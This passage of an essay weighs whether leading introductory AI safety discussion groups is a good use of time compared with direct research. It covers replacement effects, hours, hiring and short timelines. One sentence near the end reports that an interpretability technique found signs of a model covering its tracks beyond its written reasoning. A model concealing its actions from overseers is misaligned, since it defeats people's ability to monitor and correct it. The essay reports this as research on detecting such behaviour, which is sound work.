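Such a low threshold is this argument's main strength, but it also makes the argument almost impossible to check. If 5% of participants would enter the field anyway, a conventional trial would need more than 100,000 people in each arm to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points, and BlueDot Impact has trained only about 12,000 people in AI safety and biosecurity combined. A poor facilitator could also do harm that nobody would notice. 80,000 Hours warns that a bad first impression may put off the most capable people, who have high standards and good alternatives, though it thinks few people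 give up on AI safety for that reason.

### If someone else would have led the group

The calculation so far compares having a facilitator with having nobody. If another competent person would have led the group, its members would have had much the same course, and the facilitator can take credit only for the difference.

Suppose a group adds a tenth of a working year of direct work through its members. This is close to the 80,000 Hours estimate of one career for every nine groups, if each career adds only one year of direct work. BlueDot's estimate for 2022 is higher, at about one redirected career for every two groups of eight, but this may overstate the groups' effect because people without a place can still read the free materials or apply again. The table gives the result in hundredths of a working year.

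| What would have happened without this facilitator | Gain through members | Gain after subtracting the 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The group would not have run | 10 | +8.3 |
| A one-in-five chance that it would not have run; otherwise an equally good replacement | 2 | +0.3 |
| A replacement would have achieved 95% as much | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| An equally good replacement would have led it | 0 | −1.7 |

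On these numbers, if a replacement would be just as good, facilitating breaks even at about a 17% chance that no replacement would turn up. But a replacement who isn't needed gets thirty hours back. If they would spend those hours on direct work as valuable as the work the facilitator gave up, the field loses nothing, because the two people have only swapped tasks. If they would spend the hours on leisure, the field still loses the facilitator's direct work. Either way, the replacement misses out on the contacts the facilitator makes, so some of the networking benefit is private.

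Facilitators used to be hard to replace at BlueDot. In 2022 it struggled to find enough and sent last-minute messages around its network, and it describes the shortage as a significant barrier to growth. Jones reports that the number of facilitators still limited the number of places in March 2024. An extra facilitator in those years probably allowed another six to ten people to take the course, although they would have been the applicants BlueDot was least keen to accept.

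Teaching fellows then eased the shortage. BlueDot still pays existing facilitators a reduced rate to take additional groups, so a new facilitator's replacement may be someone who already facilitates and has prepared the material. That person costs $600 less over six sessions. It isn't clear how many existing facilitators have free evenings.

It is also unclear how much a replacement would change the discussion. Neither BlueDot's 2022 follow-up nor Jones's retrospectives compare teaching fellows' groups with those of ordinary facilitators. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 20% of end-of-course survey responses mentioned facilitators among the most valuable parts of the course, while 63% mentioned the readings and exercises and 50% the group discussions. Jones also thought that the facilitator's questions made a significant difference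 to discussions. A competent replacement using the same session plan would probably preserve most of the value, but a careless one might not.

Local groups have fewer people to fall back on. The organiser of the Christchurch course reports finding a new co-facilitator for the following semester in *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew*. At UBC, only one participant from the first term wanted to facilitate in the second. Applications for the introductory course fell from 58 to 26 that term, and the number of groups fell from four to two. The organisers had nobody to lead an introductory governance course, so they ran a drop-in policy reading group that averaged about five people. Students who miss out locally can apply to BlueDot, but it rejects more than half of the applications to its AGI strategy course.

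## The case that facilitating delays direct work

When a local group has nobody else to lead its course, the facilitator is often a student who could have started a research project instead. Critics of that choice argue that introductory discussions take hours away from research, which teaches skills that discussion does not. They also argue that employers and fellowships judge candidates mainly by the research or policy work they have produced, and that a field in which newcomers mostly teach newcomers may grow without getting more done.

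### What people learn by doing research

A researcher at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation, writes in *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024) that "people generally overestimate how much they should upskill". Some people do need to study first, for example if they can't program, but the researcher thinks three to six months of study alone is usually inefficient. Someone who starts on a small open problem soon finds out what they need to learn, and has a project to show an employer at the end.

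Research also teaches habits that are hard to pick up from reading. The Timaeus researcher's list includes testing ideas with little effort and dropping the bad ones, keeping experiment notes that still make sense months later, and carrying on while stuck, as researchers are much of the time. A facilitator can lead a two-hour discussion of reward hacking without practising any of these. The same researcher recommends AI Safety Fundamentals as an overview of the field, so the complaint applies to people who stay with introductory material after they have understood it.

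Madeleine L (2026), in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, collected similar advice for newcomers, mostly from conversations at a conference in Oxford that September, and summed it up in one person's words: "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reasoning is that newcomers need to correct their views quickly, so they must first have some. Leading a group is one way to do things with other people, and a participant's objection may well change the facilitator's mind. But facilitators spend most of a session drawing out other people's opinions, so working on a project with a collaborator probably tests their own views more often.

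An organiser at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub goes further in *Two Buckets*, and wants to offer technically excellent students hackathons, computing power, access to researchers and concrete projects, followed by one entry-level research programme. The organiser writes that these students "should not waste their time developing threat models", meaning accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A reader replied that they should spend at least some time on this. The organiser does recommend reading groups for people who might one day decide what the field works on. On this view, leading an introductory course is a poor use of time for a gifted mathematician who mainly wants to do mathematics, but could suit someone who enjoys arguing about priorities.

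### How many hours are at stake

The objection is stronger the more time someone spends facilitating. For comparison, AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* teaches technical skills part-time. Participants work through the ARENA exercises that suit their goals on up to fourteen Saturdays, from nine to five, with help from an instructor.

| Activity | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
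| A small open problem meant to fill a weekend | 16, and probably more |
| Facilitating one current BlueDot course of six sessions | 30 |
| Facilitating one group in the older 14-week format | 70 |
| Studying ARENA material on 14 Saturdays in Montréal | 112 |
| Founding and running the Christchurch course | 150 |
| Attending ARENA full-time for four to five weeks | 160 to 200, at 40 hours a week |
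| A 16-week BlueDot teaching fellowship | 240 to 480 |

Facilitating one current BlueDot course takes less than a full working week, spread over a month or more. A newcomer could use the same time for a first attempt at a small problem, but would not get through much of ARENA. Many facilitators work or study during the day and lead their groups in the evening, when they might not have done any research anyway, so facilitating may hardly delay their direct work.

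Facilitating several courses takes a lot of time. Four BlueDot courses in a row take about 120 hours, slightly more than the whole Montréal programme. Running three groups at once takes less time, roughly 54 hours, if the facilitator prepares only once. In late 2026, Étienne Langlois was due to lead the Monday sessions of AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* and share the Tuesday sessions of its *Frontier AI Governance course*. Those sessions add up to 33 hours of discussion in about five weeks, not counting preparation.

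Founding a course takes about as long as a bootcamp. The Christchurch organiser still considered it the most impactful thing they had done that year, and it gave them experience with publicity and organising that an ordinary facilitator doesn't get. A teaching fellowship can take as long as two or three bootcamps, and at thirty hours a week it leaves little time for research. An aspiring researcher would need a good reason to take one, such as needing the income or wanting to find out whether they prefer teaching.

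### What employers and fellowships look for

*Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026) describes how much a research record can matter. Yong, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, applied for jobs in both AI safety and multilingual AI in autumn 2025. Most of the opportunities were in multilingual AI, because Yong had published less on core AI safety topics. Yong turned down the offers, postponed graduation and did AI safety research on the Astra Fellowship. A new search in mid-May 2026 led to attractive offers within about a month.

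Yong concluded that "only one or two papers really matter" in such a search. This supports the objection, since even an experienced researcher needed work on the right subject. But it also limits the objection, because someone who already has one or two strong papers can probably spare a few evenings for a group, though anyone without one should probably prioritize writing it. Yong was applying for research scientist jobs, and employers hiring for policy or engineering may weigh papers differently.

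Fellowships can be more open to beginners. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which covers programmes for people outside the usual academic and company routes, most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine learning publications. Applicants without publications still need to stand out, and a small finished project is likely to help them more than having led a discussion.

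The timing of a group may matter more than its length. According to cleverhack, programmes typically recruit once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. By October 2026, many had already closed applications for the winter. A thirty-hour commitment that leaves a facilitator too busy to finish an application could therefore delay them by six months or a year. The same commitment might cause almost no delay if it fell between deadlines.

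Facilitators can also make their work easier for employers to judge by publishing the explanations they write for their sessions, as Reynolds did with his course notes. The Timaeus researcher later learned that one of their blog posts had been fairly influential in getting them hired. However, turning notes into a good post takes extra time.

Knowing the arguments also has some value in interviews. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises engineers to work out which AI safety issues they care about, because otherwise "hiring managers don't care how good of an engineer you are". A facilitator has spent weeks discussing those issues with sceptical people. This practice won't replace engineering skill, but it could help a good engineer who has never had to defend an opinion about AI risk.

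Leading a group is better preparation for running a fellowship than for a research post. 80,000 Hours recommends facilitating to people with experience who want to try field-building, and has seen many student organisers do well in other field-building roles. But it also warns that field-builders' knowledge is often shallow and that they may get less training from senior colleagues than researchers do.

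### When newcomers teach newcomers

The third claim concerns the whole field. *Now what* says new field-builders commonly think that bringing in two people like themselves would double their impact, and calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" (EA stands for effective altruism). The post accepts that recruiting people is valuable, but points out that if everybody did it, "you would end up with no one doing object level work", meaning direct work. A participant who goes on to lead a group contributes to research or policy only once someone further along the chain starts doing that work.

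Many more people have been introduced to AI safety than work on it. In an October 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog, Dewi Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot alone has trained several times that number. Many of its graduates never meant to change careers, but the gap suggests that another introductory group is most useful when it finds unusually able people or helps participants take a next step.

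However, the field is far from a point where everyone recruits. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimated that about 2,000 people would train in AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work, according to 80,000 Hours. Most facilitators also spend only a few hours a week on the role, alongside other commitments.

Doing research does not guarantee useful output either. The Cambridge organiser argues in *Two Buckets* that AI safety has so many unexplored questions that it is fairly easy to get a paper into a good conference, so people keep working on ideas they don't expect to succeed. Field-building programmes count those papers and career changes as signs of success, for lack of a better measure. If the organiser is right, a student who declines to facilitate a group in order to write a paper nobody needs does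 not help the field more than one who facilitates.

### Field-building against research careers

Chris Strahle, who facilitates for BlueDot, argued in October 2026 that even people with strong technical skills should work on finding and developing talent. The post, "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent", appeared on BlueDot Impact's blog, and Strahle admits in its subtitle that "my identity got in the way of impact". BlueDot has an interest in this conclusion because it needs such people for its courses.

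Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, makes a related argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal thinks that many of the people whom organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would miss least could do more good by founding or joining new field-building organisations. Bergal relies partly on conversations and on surveys by Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a particular field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path.

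That is good evidence that such projects matter to people who enter the field, but it leaves out everyone who took part and did something else, and some of those who entered would have found another way in. It is also weak evidence about leading one discussion group, because Bergal has in mind people who could build an organisation, a much bigger job that requires much rarer skills.

Employers do report a shortage of people for these jobs. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, which had thousands of applicants for one round of its policy fellowship but found only a handful of qualified candidates for a job helping to run it, which it was trying to fill in the same period. Leaders across the field told 80,000 Hours that many people in direct roles should switch to field-building.

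The shortage may partly reflect how organisations hire. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* suspects that organisations misjudge their needs and so write the wrong job requirements. The commenter also objects to calling every non-technical role "generalist" when each is a specialism. They doubt that able people find the field attractive, since employers demand full commitment to the mission and depend on donations. Someone who has led a few groups therefore can't assume they will find a job in the field.

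On this view, more people should try technical research before they settle on anything else. People find it hard to tell whether they would be good at research until they have done some, and an exceptional researcher may achieve far more than an average one, so a few months' trial could be worthwhile even for someone who will probably not succeed. The trial would also help those who return to field-building, because technical people tend to listen to someone who understands their work. Trying research first keeps more options open, because it's easier to move from direct work into field-building than back again. A student group may also attract more people who want to do research if its leaders do research than if it only holds discussions.

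Some people can do direct work and develop talent at the same time. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* (2026) attributes part of the researcher Owain Evans's influence to working through fellowships such as MATS, which brought new people to the problems he was studying. Several of them went on to work with AI companies or join them. An experienced researcher who wants to develop talent may do more by supervising two or three projects than by leading an introductory group, because supervising also produces research.

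### If advanced AI arrives soon

Timelines, or estimates of how soon AI will match or surpass people at most work, affect both how much harm a delay does and how valuable it is to train newcomers. Some people in the field now expect very little time. Kendiukhov (2026) noted on 1 December in *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* that a post about preparing for artificial general intelligence within a year had started a lot of discussion.

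If someone has ten working years left in which their work could matter, facilitating a single group for thirty hours takes less than 0.2% of that time, and a 480-hour teaching fellowship takes under 3%. With only one year left, the group still takes only 1.7%, but the fellowship takes 27%.

Research can also have an effect quickly, which makes the hours lost to facilitating more valuable. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* gives the example of activation oracles, a method for describing a model's internal activity in words. Researchers on the MATS fellowship published it in December 2025. Within months, Anthropic was using a technique based on it to test its model Claude Mythos, and found signs of the model covering its tracks that did not appear in its written reasoning. However, those researchers had an outstanding mentor, and a beginner could not expect the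 same impact from thirty hours of research.

AI agents can now do much of the routine work on a research project. Kendiukhov keeps a list of tasks ready for them, and some of the agents' unplanned findings have ended up in published papers. An hour of a researcher's attention may therefore achieve more than it used to. But agents can also keep running while the researcher leads a discussion.

Short timelines also reduce what participants can contribute. If only a year remains and a participant takes nine months to start useful work, they have three months left. To make up for the thirty hours, the facilitator would then have to raise one participant's chance of entering the field by nearly seven percentage points instead of 1.7.

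Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disagree about how much this matters. One, who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that most people's impact on AI safety doesn't come through research, and that newcomers don't need five years of experience now that AI models can fill gaps in what they know. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and therefore thinks most capacity-building work still looks very good on short timelines, but is less sure about programmes for high-school students.

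The strength of this objection depends largely on what the facilitator could be doing now. An experienced researcher gives up work that could help immediately in return for work that participants may do later. The argument from short timelines is therefore strongest against facilitating by experienced researchers, whom BlueDot now prefers to hire. A student who isn't ready for research gives up training, which would also take time to lead to useful work. Either could shorten the wait by leading a group of experienced engineers or civil servants, who might be able to start direct work within months.
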